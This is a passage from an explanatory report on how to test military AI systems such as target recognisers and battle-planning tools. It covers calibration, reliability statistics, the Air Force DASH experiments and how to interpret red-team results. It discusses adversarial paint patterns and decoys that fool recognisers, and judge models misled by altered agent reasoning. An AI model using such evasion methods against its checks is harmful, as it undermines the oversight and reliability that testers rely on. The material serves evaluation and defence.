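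Known answers also contain errors. If three labels in a hundred are wrong, a perfect recogniser will score 97 per cent. In a field trial, testers can't use a satellite receiver accurate to five metres to check whether a drone located a target to within three metres.

Testers can check an output against fixed rules without knowing the right answer. For example, a plan must not send one aircraft to two places at once, route a convoy through a minefield or use more fuel than the tanks hold. Software can check thousands of plans against such rules, and any violation proves a fault. Passing proves much less, since a plan can obey every rule and still be bad. For agents, the rules can also cover the order of actions, such as requiring a second sensor to confirm the target before a strike request goes out. Richard and colleagues recommend such checks because they work even when an agent's wording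 varies between runs, but testers must first define which events to record.

### Consistency between related inputs

Testers often know how two answers should relate even when they know neither answer. If f is the system, x an input and T a change to that input, the relation is

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

where T′ is the change that T should cause in the output. Checking such relations is called metamorphic testing.

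Suppose a drone looking straight down photographs a vehicle. The recogniser reports a missile launcher facing the top of the picture, centred 200 pixels from the left edge and 300 from the top, in a picture 1,000 pixels square. T turns the picture 90 degrees clockwise. T′ changes the reported answer to match, keeping the type the same but moving the centre to 700 pixels from the left and 200 from the top, and making the vehicle face right. If the recogniser reports a fuel lorry in the turned picture, at least one of its answers is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing what the vehicle was. *TigAug* (2025) applies the same idea to traffic-light detectors. Adding rain to a picture should not change the detections, but moving a light should move its detection.

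A violation does not show which of the two answers is wrong, and a recogniser that wrongly reports a fuel lorry both times will pass. Testers also need to set a tolerance, or a bounding box that shifts by one pixel will count as a failure. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) counts only moderate and large deviations as violations and leaves the limits to experts in each field.

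The rule that rotating a picture shouldn't change the recogniser's answer is wrong for synthetic aperture radar. A vehicle blocks the radar beam and casts a shadow on the side away from the sensor. According to *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), this shadow lies above the vehicle in MSTAR, a dataset of radar pictures of military vehicles, so the researchers rotated the pictures only slightly. In the layout the recogniser is designed for, a picture turned upside down would show the shadow pointing towards the radar, which is impossible. A changed answer on that picture therefore isn't evidence that the recogniser would fail in service.

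Rotating a vehicle is also different from rotating its radar image. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. The system should still identify the same type of vehicle, but testing this requires new radar images taken from other directions. Developers rotate existing images to enlarge small training sets. *A Task-Driven and Quality-Assured Agent Framework for SAR Data Generation* (2026) credits this with more stable recognition but warns that it can distort shadows and reflections. A distorted image may be useful for training but invalid as a test.

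Relations between texts are harder to get right. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on three language models, all now old. On average, 18 per cent of the tests found a violation. The researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand, and only about 60 per cent were real faults. If that sample was typical, the true rate was nearer 11 per cent. They attribute most of the false alarms to the relations, not the models, so newer models would not remove the problem.

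A typical relation requires a model to give the same answer to a paraphrase. "Do not fire unless fired upon" and "return fire if fired upon" look like paraphrases, but the first permits returning fire and the second orders it. An expert should therefore approve each relation before use. Allowing verdicts other than pass and fail also helps. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) includes "inconclusive" and a verdict for inputs outside the relation's domain, which would suit the upside-down radar picture.

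### Comparing independent systems

Testers can also give the same input to two systems and investigate wherever they disagree. How well this works depends on how independent the systems are. If two recognisers each misread one picture in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one in a hundred. If they learned from the same pictures and fail on the same ones, both could be wrong on one in ten, and the comparison would reveal none of those errors. Mughal and Bilal rate a separately developed program as the strongest reference and agreement among several programs written by the same language model as the weakest. The differential search used on ACAS X likewise cannot reveal faults that the old and new systems share.

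### Grading plans that have no single right answer

Experts have to grade the plans that the rules don't exclude. In blind grading, they don't know whether a person or a machine wrote a plan. Someone outside the panel removes names and times, puts the plans into one format and shuffles them. Each expert then grades alone, against written criteria, before any discussion. Adding a few plans with known faults shows how many faults the graders miss, and repeating some plans shows whether each grader is consistent.

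Agreement between graders needs a correction for chance. Suppose two experts grade 100 plans. Both pass 70 of them, both fail 10, and they disagree on 20, with each passing 10 that the other fails. They agree on 80 per cent, but two graders who each passed 80 per cent at random would agree on 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieved:

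κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.38 is poor support for a pass rate. Low agreement often means the criteria are too vague, in which case the panel should rewrite them and grade again. High agreement doesn't prove the grades are correct either, because a panel of Air Force officers may all overlook the same mistake in a plan that relies on a Navy destroyer.

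Language models can grade far more plans than experts can, but Richard and colleagues consider them better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. They cite Weng, Feng and Xie, who found that rewording the criteria without changing their meaning changed the models' verdicts. They also cite an experiment in which Khalifa and colleagues altered an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, and the judging models' false-positive rates rose by up to 90 per cent.

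### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared human and machine planning in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the first, in which American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The Air Force reported decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions, and machine errors "on par with human error". Because the staff used AI only in the second scenario, practice may explain part of the gain.

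For DASH 2, in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that choose a weapon for an identified target. The final runs compared crews with and without the tools. Officials described the results differently. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave his account in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The official release is Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, spoke to reporters days later.

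| Account of DASH 2 | Speed and quantity | Quality of the machines' options |
|---|---|---|
| Ohlund | 16 times faster, 30 times as many | Errors "commensurate with human error"; one company's tool about 70% viable and valid |
| Official release | Under 10 seconds, 30 times as many | Accuracy "on par with human performance" |
| General Claude | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Not all viable |

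The statements about quality can all be true, because a tool can match human crews and still produce many unsound options if the crews do too. None of the three accounts gives the crews' error rate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were sound, a crew would have to weed out about 90 unsound ones per problem. The tools ranked their options, so a more useful figure would be the share of the top few that were sound. Ohlund added that a single fix would have raised the share of sound options from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent, but that is a projection.

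As an example of such a mistake, General Claude told The War Zone that a tool might pick an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud over the target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct.

The task in DASH 3, in September 2025, was to produce complete courses of action, and British and Canadian operators took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The best machine tool produced options in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them met that standard. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations.

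He also gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The crews had to remember about 20 pages of new material and work with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data for its software beforehand. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

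The comparison also measures the best tool against people in general. Neither the release nor Breaking Defense gives the other tools' scores, the number of plans graded, who graded them, or whether the grading was blind. Without the number of plans, readers cannot calculate a margin of error for either percentage. The simulation could not fully represent the weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the tools had overcome the kind of error General Claude described two months after DASH 2.

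Later experiments have not settled the matter. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool into one workflow. Ohlund said that analysis was continuing, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports on workload and software integration in the most recent sprint but does not say what share of the plans were viable.

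### Refusals, obvious errors and plausible errors

An AI planner asked to choose a weapon for an air mission in cloudy weather could decline to answer, propose a tank, or propose an infrared-guided bomb, whose guidance can fail in cloud. All three outputs fail to meet the request, but a tired officer is most likely to overlook the problem with the bomb. Testers should therefore record how serious each failure would be and how likely someone is to notice it.

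Suppose planner A gives 12 refusals, 2 obvious errors and 1 plausible error in 100 requests, while planner B gives 2 refusals, 2 obvious errors and 6 plausible errors. B has fewer failures in total, 10 against A's 15. But if the staff notice every refusal, 95 per cent of the obvious errors and 30 per cent of the plausible ones, they will miss on average 4.3 of B's errors per 100 requests, compared with 0.8 of A's.

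A refusal may do as much harm as a wrong answer, for example when an air-defence system declines to classify a missile that is 30 seconds away. Reporting the classes separately is better than merging them into a weighted score, because the right weights depend on the mission. The detection rates should come from trials with real operators, since the engineers who wrote the errors will find them obvious.

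### Calibration error

An operator could catch more plausible errors if the system's stated confidence were lower when it was wrong. To measure how far confidence can be relied on, testers sort the outputs into groups, or bins, by stated confidence and compare each bin's confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, N is the total, a_b is the share of the bin that is right and c_b is its average stated confidence. The table shows invented results for a recogniser on the same 1,000 pictures, first clear and then with haze added.

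| Stated confidence | Clear: pictures | Clear: right | Haze: pictures | Haze: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 58% | 300 | 45% |
| 80% | 300 | 79% | 300 | 55% |
| 95% | 500 | 94% | 400 | 70% |

The error is 1.2 percentage points for the clear pictures (0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) and 22 points for the hazy ones. With the hazy pictures, accuracy fell from 82 to 58 per cent, while average confidence fell only from about 84 to 80 per cent. The number of wrong answers given with 95 per cent confidence rose from 30 to 120.

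A low calibration error does not make a recogniser useful. If a recogniser got about 82 per cent of clear pictures right and assigned 82 per cent confidence to every one, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help an operator tell right answers from wrong ones. Testers should look at the confident mistakes separately.

Confidence can stay high under stress because of how most recognisers calculate it. The network gives each class a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two classes, the result depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 4 for "lorry" and 1 for "launcher" give 95 per cent for "lorry", and so do scores of −6 and −9, even though both are low. If the network is shown a type of vehicle that wasn't in its training data, it still divides the 100 per cent between those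 two classes.

Developers can improve calibration by dividing all the scores by a constant. Dividing by 1.5 lowers the 95 per cent to 88. But they choose the constant using ordinary data, so it may not suit haze or a new sensor. In radar, the 2025 review of target recognition reports that models trained under standard conditions are often less accurate when the viewing angle, the target's configuration or the sensor's settings change. Testers have to measure separately whether confidence falls too, since Major General Simpson's recogniser was highly confident on data it mostly got wrong. They should therefore calculate the calibration error for each stress condition, because an average would hide the worst.

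### Abstention and unfamiliar inputs

A system can also abstain, giving no answer and passing the case to a person. The simplest method is to set a confidence threshold, but this fails when the system's confidence is poorly calibrated. Suppose the recogniser in the table answers only when its confidence is at least 95 per cent. On clear pictures it answers half the time, and 6 per cent of those answers are wrong. In haze it still answers 40 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent of those answers are wrong. Testers should report both the share of cases answered and the error rate among them, since a system can lower its error rate by answering very few cases.

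Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs. A detector can measure how far the network's internal representation of a picture lies from those of the training pictures, or run several separately trained models and flag the pictures on which they disagree. Either way, someone has to choose a threshold, and the detector's usefulness to the operator depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of unfamiliar pictures and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. If one picture in a hundred is unfamiliar, 10,000 pictures produce 575 flags, of which only 80 are correct. If the unit moves to a new region and half the pictures are unfamiliar, 94 per cent of the flags are correct.

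A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs does not show whether the output is wrong. A recogniser may correctly identify a snow-covered launcher even if its training data included no snow, and it may misidentify an ordinary lorry in good light. An enemy can also design an input that the detector treats as familiar. For each picture, the tester should record whether the detector flagged it and whether the recogniser's label was right, because unflagged errors reach the operator without a warning. The test should also include kinds of input that the developers did not use to set the detector's threshold, because a detector tuned on fog may not flag a new sensor angle.

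## From test failures to error rates and reliability margins

A tester who finds four unacceptable outputs among 200 has measured a failure rate of 2 per cent. The true rate could be well above that, because 200 cases are only a sample. How far above depends on how many cases the tester ran and how the tester chose them. The arithmetic is simplest when the tester draws cases at random from the conditions the system will meet and no result affects another.

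### Random trials

The number of failures in random trials follows the binomial distribution, the same one that describes coin tosses. If p̂ is the share of n trials that failed, the usual textbook interval for 95 per cent confidence is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Four failures in 200 give an interval from 0.1 to 3.9 per cent. The formula breaks down when failures are rare. With no failures at all, the part under the root is zero and the interval has no width, as if 200 clean trials had proved the system perfect. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) avoids this problem by using the Wilson interval:

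(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For four failures in 200 runs, the Wilson interval is 0.8 to 5.0 per cent, with an upper end about one percentage point higher than the normal approximation gives. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods and found that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals did best on small pass-or-fail samples. The Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval is a little wider, at 0.5 to 5.0 per cent. It contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, which makes it a cautious choice for safety claims.

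The Pentagon requires statistics of this kind but leaves the numbers to each programme. In its manual on operational testing, it calls for "robust statistical analysis" but sets no confidence level or number of trials, and it tells test agencies to define their own criteria for an adequate test. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds a similar gap in the core rules for buying software, which are less specific about pass marks for systems whose outputs vary by chance. Separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office covers that subject.

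### Passing without a single failure

Suppose a system gives an acceptable output with probability R, its reliability. It will pass n independent trials in a row with probability Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, the tester needs enough trials that a system exactly at R would pass them all with a probability of no more than 1 − C. Solving Rⁿ = 1 − C gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

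For 95 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence, n is ln(0.10)/ln(0.95), or 44.9, so the tester needs 45 clean trials, meaning trials without failures. For 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, n is 298.1, so the tester needs 299. The rule of three is a shortcut for 95 per cent confidence. If n trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. For 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1 per cent.

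Each failure increases the number of trials needed to support the same claim. For 95 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence, a tester needs 77 trials in all if there is one failure and 105 if there are two. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with control software trained by trial and reward, suggests adding trials only while the target still looks achievable. The tester has to decide in advance when to stop, because repeated attempts make a pass more likely. A system that is exactly 95 per cent reliable has a 10 per cent chance of completing 45 trials without a failure, but if its maker can repeat the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is 65 per cent.

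Short tests also reject good systems. A system that is 99 per cent reliable would fail the 45-trial test 36 per cent of the time. Planning for 77 trials and allowing one failure reduces this to 18 per cent, with no loss of confidence in the systems that pass.

Rarer failures take many more trials to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a language model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand. The model would get through a 520-prompt benchmark without a failure 59 per cent of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes nearly 3,000 prompts, or nearly 30,000 for a model that fails once in ten thousand prompts. No missile programme could afford that many live firings, so claims about very rare failures have to rest partly on simulation or other evidence.

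### What a successful attack proves

Hostile testers choose their cases, so these formulas don't apply to what they find. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 paint patterns on a launcher, and three of them hide it from a recogniser. This proves that the recogniser has a weakness, but not that it will fail in 0.3 per cent of cases. How often it fails will depend on whether an enemy discovers one of the three patterns, since an enemy who did would use it every time. The formulas don't apply to failures from a boundary search or a covering array either, because those cases are also chosen.

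An unsuccessful attack is harder to interpret. According to Kaur, an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each guided by the last, has run only one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator and no shared notes. The value of each trial as evidence depends on how well the attackers tell weak systems from sound ones. If a team breaks 90 per cent of weak systems and 10 per cent of sound ones, its failure to break a system lowers the odds that the system is weak by a factor of nine. If it breaks 85 per cent of sound systems instead, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. A programme can estimate the team's success rate on weak systems by giving it a system with a known weakness. Few organisations publish such a check, and the rate for sound systems is harder to measure.

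An average over many attacks doesn't show how much an enemy gains by choosing among them. Suppose that, out of 100 vehicles, pattern A hides 40 and pattern B hides 20, including 10 that A also hides. Picking a pattern at random for each vehicle hides 30 per cent on average. Painting A on every vehicle hides 40 per cent, and an enemy who knows which pattern suits each vehicle can hide 50 per cent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the same three measures for attacks on language models and uses the differences between them to show what the attacker gains from adapting.

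*Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten image classifiers under several different limits on how the attack could change the picture. Accuracy averaged over these limits was 12 percentage points lower than under the one limit testers usually apply, and accuracy under the worst limit was 23.5 points lower. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) ran 432 versions of one attack against six defended agents and found that versions that beat one defence often failed against another, so a tester who tries only a few versions may miss the dangerous one. The paper recommends reporting the worst result, or the average over a fixed share of the worst results, such as the worst tenth.

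### Weighting failures by condition

Even random trials give the wrong failure rate if the mix of conditions in the test differs from the mix in service. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy will be 94 per cent in a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent with 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the figure is 90.7 per cent.

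The remedy is to measure each condition separately and then weight the results by how often the condition occurs in use:

expected failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where p is the failure rate in each condition and w is that condition's share of all cases. The table shows invented results for a target recogniser after 200 independent trials in each of four conditions, with Wilson intervals and two possible mixes.

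| Condition | Failure rate | 95% interval | Planned mix | Mix with many decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 0.8–5.0% | 70% | 42% |
| Haze | 6% | 3.5–10.2% | 20% | 12% |
| Snow | 25% | 19.5–31.4% | 8% | 6% |
| Decoys | 45% | 38.3–51.9% | 2% | 40% |

With the planned mix, the expected failure rate is 1.4 + 1.2 + 2.0 + 0.9 = 5.5 per cent. If the enemy puts out enough decoys to make them 40 per cent of cases, the same recogniser's expected failure rate is 0.8 + 0.7 + 1.5 + 18.0, or about 21 per cent. Pooling the 800 trials would give 19.5 per cent, which is not the expected rate for either mix.

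More testing would not settle which failure rate to use. The standard error of a weighted rate is the square root of the sum of w²p(1 − p)/n over the conditions. This gives 95 per cent error margins of 1.6 points for the planned mix and 2.9 points for the one with many decoys, so the two ranges, 3.9 to 7.1 per cent and 18 to 24 per cent, do not overlap. The difference comes from what the enemy does, which intelligence officers can estimate better than testers can. If the requirement allows 10 per cent failures and the other three conditions keep their relative shares, the enemy can push the failure rate over the limit by using decoys in only about 13 per cent of cases.

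An enemy can also choose to attack in snow or haze, so it partly controls the other weights too. Testers should therefore report the failure rate for each condition, state the mix of conditions behind any average, and add a worst case. Here the worst case is a 45 per cent failure rate, if every case involves decoys. The conditions may need splitting further. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that if we know only that a model keeps 90 per cent accuracy under attack, we know nothing about the cases that are easiest to attack. For example, the failures could all involve the type of launcher that the commander most needs to find.

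For the planned mix, American programmes can start from the Operational Mode Summary/Mission Profile, which describes how and where units expect to use a system. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, calls for tests that stress a system at least to the limits of this profile and, for some systems, beyond them.

Conditions also occur together, and listing the probability of every combination by hand is impractical. In Wiesbrock's method, the tester states how often each condition occurs and how one depends on another, such as snow on temperature. Software then calculates the probability of each combination and draws test cases in those proportions. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic trains, which face changing weather and seasons but not an opponent who studies them.

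### The reliability margin

A system's failure rate in haze depends on how thick the haze was in the test. The reliability margin is how much thicker the haze can get before the system misses its requirement. The tester reads this margin off a degradation curve, which plots performance at several levels of haze. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the possibility that robustness need not be a rate, and a margin in metres of visibility is one practical alternative.

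In the earlier example, planners expect visibility to fall to 1,000 metres. Here, the recogniser must be at least 80 per cent accurate, and the tester tries 200 independent pictures at each visibility level. The last column of the table gives the lower bound on the true accuracy at 95 per cent confidence. This is the lower end of the Wilson interval, with z = 1.645 because only a shortfall matters.

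| Visibility | Right out of 200 | Measured accuracy | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 184 | 92% | 88% |
| 900 m | 180 | 90% | 86% |
| 800 m | 172 | 86% | 81% |
| 700 m | 168 | 84% | 79% |
| 600 m | 162 | 81% | 76% |
| 500 m | 142 | 71% | 65% |

The recogniser's measured accuracy meets the requirement down to 600 metres, a margin of 400 metres, but the lower bound meets it only down to 800 metres, a margin of 200. An engineer who wants the best estimate would use 400 metres, but an official who has to rely on the system should use 200, because chance alone could have lifted the results at 700 and 600 metres above the pass mark.

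Testing with more pictures can reduce the difference. If accuracy at 700 metres stayed at 84 per cent, about 270 pictures would raise the lower bound to 80 per cent, so 70 more would extend the proven margin to 300 metres. At 600 metres, measured accuracy is only one point above the requirement, so proving that it meets the requirement would take about 4,300 pictures. A programme might reasonably pay for the extra pictures at 700 metres but not at 600.

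The tester should read the table from the top and stop at the first level the model fails. This procedure keeps the risk of overstating the margin at 5 per cent even though the tester checks several levels. It can't rule out a failure at an untested distance such as 750 metres, so testing a brittle model requires closely spaced levels.

A full curve is also better than one point for comparing two systems. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) found that the curves of different models under attack can cross, so a ranking at one attack strength may reverse at another. Some researchers summarise the curve by the area beneath it, but *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that this area depends on accuracy with clean inputs, so it does not fairly compare models that differ in that accuracy. For hostile inputs, the margin and worst-case accuracy measured in a test are only upper limits on the true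 values.

### Trials that are not independent

The formulas for confidence and sample size assume that each trial brings new information. Testers often run the same scenario several times, or take many pictures on one flight, and the results then tend to agree. If there are n trials in groups of m, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. The correlation ρ is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if every trial in a group gives the same result. Suppose a tester runs 50 scenarios ten times each, and ρ is 0.5. The 500 trials count as 500/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 91.

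A correlation of 0.5 is easy to reach. For pass-or-fail results, the correlation ρ is the variance of the failure rate across scenarios divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. If a third of the scenarios fail 60 per cent of the time and the others never fail, the overall rate is 20 per cent, the variance is 0.08, and ρ is 0.08/0.16 = 0.5.

Extra repetitions of the same scenarios soon stop helping. With ρ at 0.5, running the 50 scenarios a thousand times each would still provide the equivalent of only about 100 independent trials. Running 250 scenarios twice each would provide about 333 while keeping to the original total of 500 runs. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook likewise describes repeating one set of conditions as useful for measuring variability but inadequate for characterising a system. Language models still need repeated runs because their answers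 vary.

Correlation would reduce the recogniser's reliability margin as well. If the 200 pictures at each visibility came from 20 flights with ten pictures each, and ρ was 0.2, they would count as about 71 independent ones. The lower bound would then stay above 80 per cent only down to 900 metres, leaving a margin of 100 metres. This correction is approximate, and Kaur advises against putting the reduced number into an exact interval. Kaur instead recommends models that represent the grouping directly, such as the beta-binomial, in which the failure rate varies from group to group.

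Readers can't make any correction if the report doesn't state what counted as a trial. Kaur gives an example from the documentation for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic tried 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts produced a harmful response. The failure rate per prompt is 1.2 per cent, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.1 per cent. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate the rate per response because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

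Richard and colleagues note that the steps of an agent's mission are not independent trials, because each step affects the next. Treating 20 steps as 20 trials is the same mistake as treating the frames of a video as independent images.

### Estimating rare failures

Ordinary random testing wastes most of its runs when failures are rare. To measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, a tester needs about ten million runs. Importance sampling needs far fewer if the tester knows roughly where the failures are. The tester deliberately runs dangerous conditions more often than they occur, and then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

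estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ f(x) · P(x)/Q(x)

Here f(x) is 1 if run x failed and 0 if it didn't, P(x) is the probability of that run's conditions occurring in service, and Q(x) is the probability of the tester choosing them.

Suppose an underwater vehicle meets a strong tide in a narrow channel on one mission in a thousand, fails 30 per cent of the time when it does, and never fails otherwise. Its true failure rate is 0.03 per cent, so a tester would expect three failures in 10,000 random missions. If the tester instead runs 1,000 missions and includes the strong tide in half of them, about 150 will fail. Each counts for 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a failure, so the estimate is 150 × 0.002/1,000, which is again 0.03 per cent. Random testing would need nearly 600,000 missions to be as precise.

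A tester can also use this method to turn failures from a directed search into a failure rate, if the search records the probability with which it chose each input. Most of the boundary searches described earlier do not record these probabilities, and neither do human red teams.

The saving depends heavily on the claim that the vehicle never fails outside the channel, which only 500 of the missions tested. By the rule of three, 500 missions without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent outside the channel, 20 times the estimate. If one of those missions had failed, it would have counted as about two failures and raised the estimate from 0.03 to about 0.23 per cent. A tester should therefore report both the estimate and how well the sample covered the conditions assumed to be safe.

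*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used software to find the dangerous conditions. The study tested three small language models on templates for school mathematics questions, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers. The program started with random versions, recorded which details occurred in the failures, used those details more often in the next round, and repeated the process. It also kept some purely random versions so that no single failure could receive an enormous weight.

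The method worked because the failures were concentrated. On one template, 82 per cent of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In the method's best case, random testing needed 156 times as many runs as Kim and colleagues did for the same precision, but in another case it needed less than four times as many. They could also distinguish between models that looked equally good. On one template, two models that were both more than 99.9 per cent accurate had failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 per cent.

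There are two obstacles to military use. The program has nothing to learn from if the first rounds find no failures, and Kim and colleagues left out the combinations of model and template that failed too rarely. The tester also has to know P(x). Weather records can supply it for fog, but no record gives the probability that an enemy will jam a radio at the moment a vehicle enters a channel.

### What earlier evidence adds

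A programme that reaches live trials usually has results from simulators, laboratories and earlier versions. Bayesian analysis combines these earlier results with the new data. The tester first expresses the earlier evidence as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and then updates it with each new result. The Department of Defense recommends this method, among other statistical methods, in its autonomy guidebook. The STAT Center of Excellence, which advises military testers on statistics, offers guides to Bayesian reliability and to checking Bayesian models.

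For pass-or-fail trials, the usual prior is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, which work roughly like counts of earlier failures and successes. After k failures in n new trials, a becomes a + k and b becomes b + n − k. With a = 1 and no new failures, the probability that reliability is at least R is 1 − R^(b + n). For a 90 per cent probability that reliability is at least 95 per cent, b + n has to be at least 45. If the tester judges that the simulator results justify b = 20, 25 live trials without a failure are enough, instead of 45.

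The saving of 20 trials depends entirely on the simulator. If the simulator is wrong, the 25 live trials alone support the claim with only 72 per cent confidence. Simulators can be wrong, as in the underwater trials at Keyport, where the real currents had almost no relation to the simulated ones. Testers should report the result both with and without the prior, and give the simulator less weight if its predictions disagree with the live trials. They should treat a prior from an earlier version of the model with the same caution.

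Growth curves involve a similar assumption. The tester plots failures over time as engineers fix faults, then extends the curve to predict when the system will meet its requirement. The Department of Defense warns that most such models do not account for changes in the environment and that simple ones may not suit complex systems. For example, a curve from six months of desert testing is a poor guide to how often the system will fail during its first month in the Arctic.

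Bayesian reasoning also gives a better basis for choosing a confidence level than the habit of using 95 per cent. Kaur derives the required evidence from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose fielding an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. The test then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100 in favour of the lower rate, which takes 915 trials without a failure. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, it takes about 9,200. Officials may disagree about how much worse one mistake is than the other, but this method lets them debate that judgement openly.

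### Whether a single figure means anything against an enemy

Some sources treat a single reliability figure as essential, and others treat it as misleading. Wiesbrock argues that only statistical results can show whether a learned system is good enough, because someone can always find an input that it gets wrong. A planner deciding how many drones to send also needs an estimate of how many will fail, and a programme office can't compare two bids without a common measure. Planners still use figures for how often a missile hits, even though enemies adapt to older weapons too.

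The objection is that a failure rate measured under one mix of conditions sets no limit on the rate under another. Kaur shows why. If all the failures lie in a region that the test almost never samples, the test will find none, but the system can still fail nearly every time in service if it is used almost entirely in that region. In civilian use this would be bad luck, but an enemy will look for such a region and try to force the system into it. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its AI guidebook that it is hard to generalise from particular tests because learned models are sensitive and opaque.

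The choice of figure can change which system a force buys. Suppose a rival to the recogniser in the earlier table fails in 8 per cent of cases in clear weather and haze, and in 15 per cent with snow or decoys. With the planned mix, the rival fails in 8.7 per cent of cases and the original in 5.5 per cent, so the original looks better. With decoys in 40 per cent of cases, the rival fails 11 per cent of the time and the original 21 per cent. If the other conditions keep their relative shares, the two systems have equal failure rates when decoys make up about 11 per cent of cases. The better choice therefore depends on whether the enemy can produce more decoys than that, which a single figure for each system would not show.

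Using only the worst case would avoid surprises, but *Robust Policy Optimization* cautions that the worst result can be too conservative a measure where less is at stake. Decoys take money, transport and crews, and an enemy who fills one valley with them has fewer for the next. A force that assumed decoys in every case might reject a recogniser that would have served it well in most of a campaign. A range of mixes that the enemy could plausibly field is more useful than either extreme.

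A single error rate can serve as a forecast for a stated mix of conditions, which is enough for planning supplies or comparing versions of the same software, but it is not a fixed property of the system. Even the 45 per cent rate for decoys applies only to the decoys in the test. If the enemy learns which decoys work and builds more of them, the rate will rise even if the weather and software stay the same. A confidence interval calculated from the original 200 trials does not account for that change in decoys.

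## How operators handle wrong outputs under pressure

Testers have to run operators and the machine through cases together to find out whether the operators catch its errors or act on them. The methods for this are less settled than those for testing a model alone. The Department of Defense calls its measures of human-machine teaming "not yet comprehensive or mature" in its guidebook on autonomous systems. The guidebook also doesn't cover decision aids that take no physical action, which would include software that recommends targets.

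### Planting known errors

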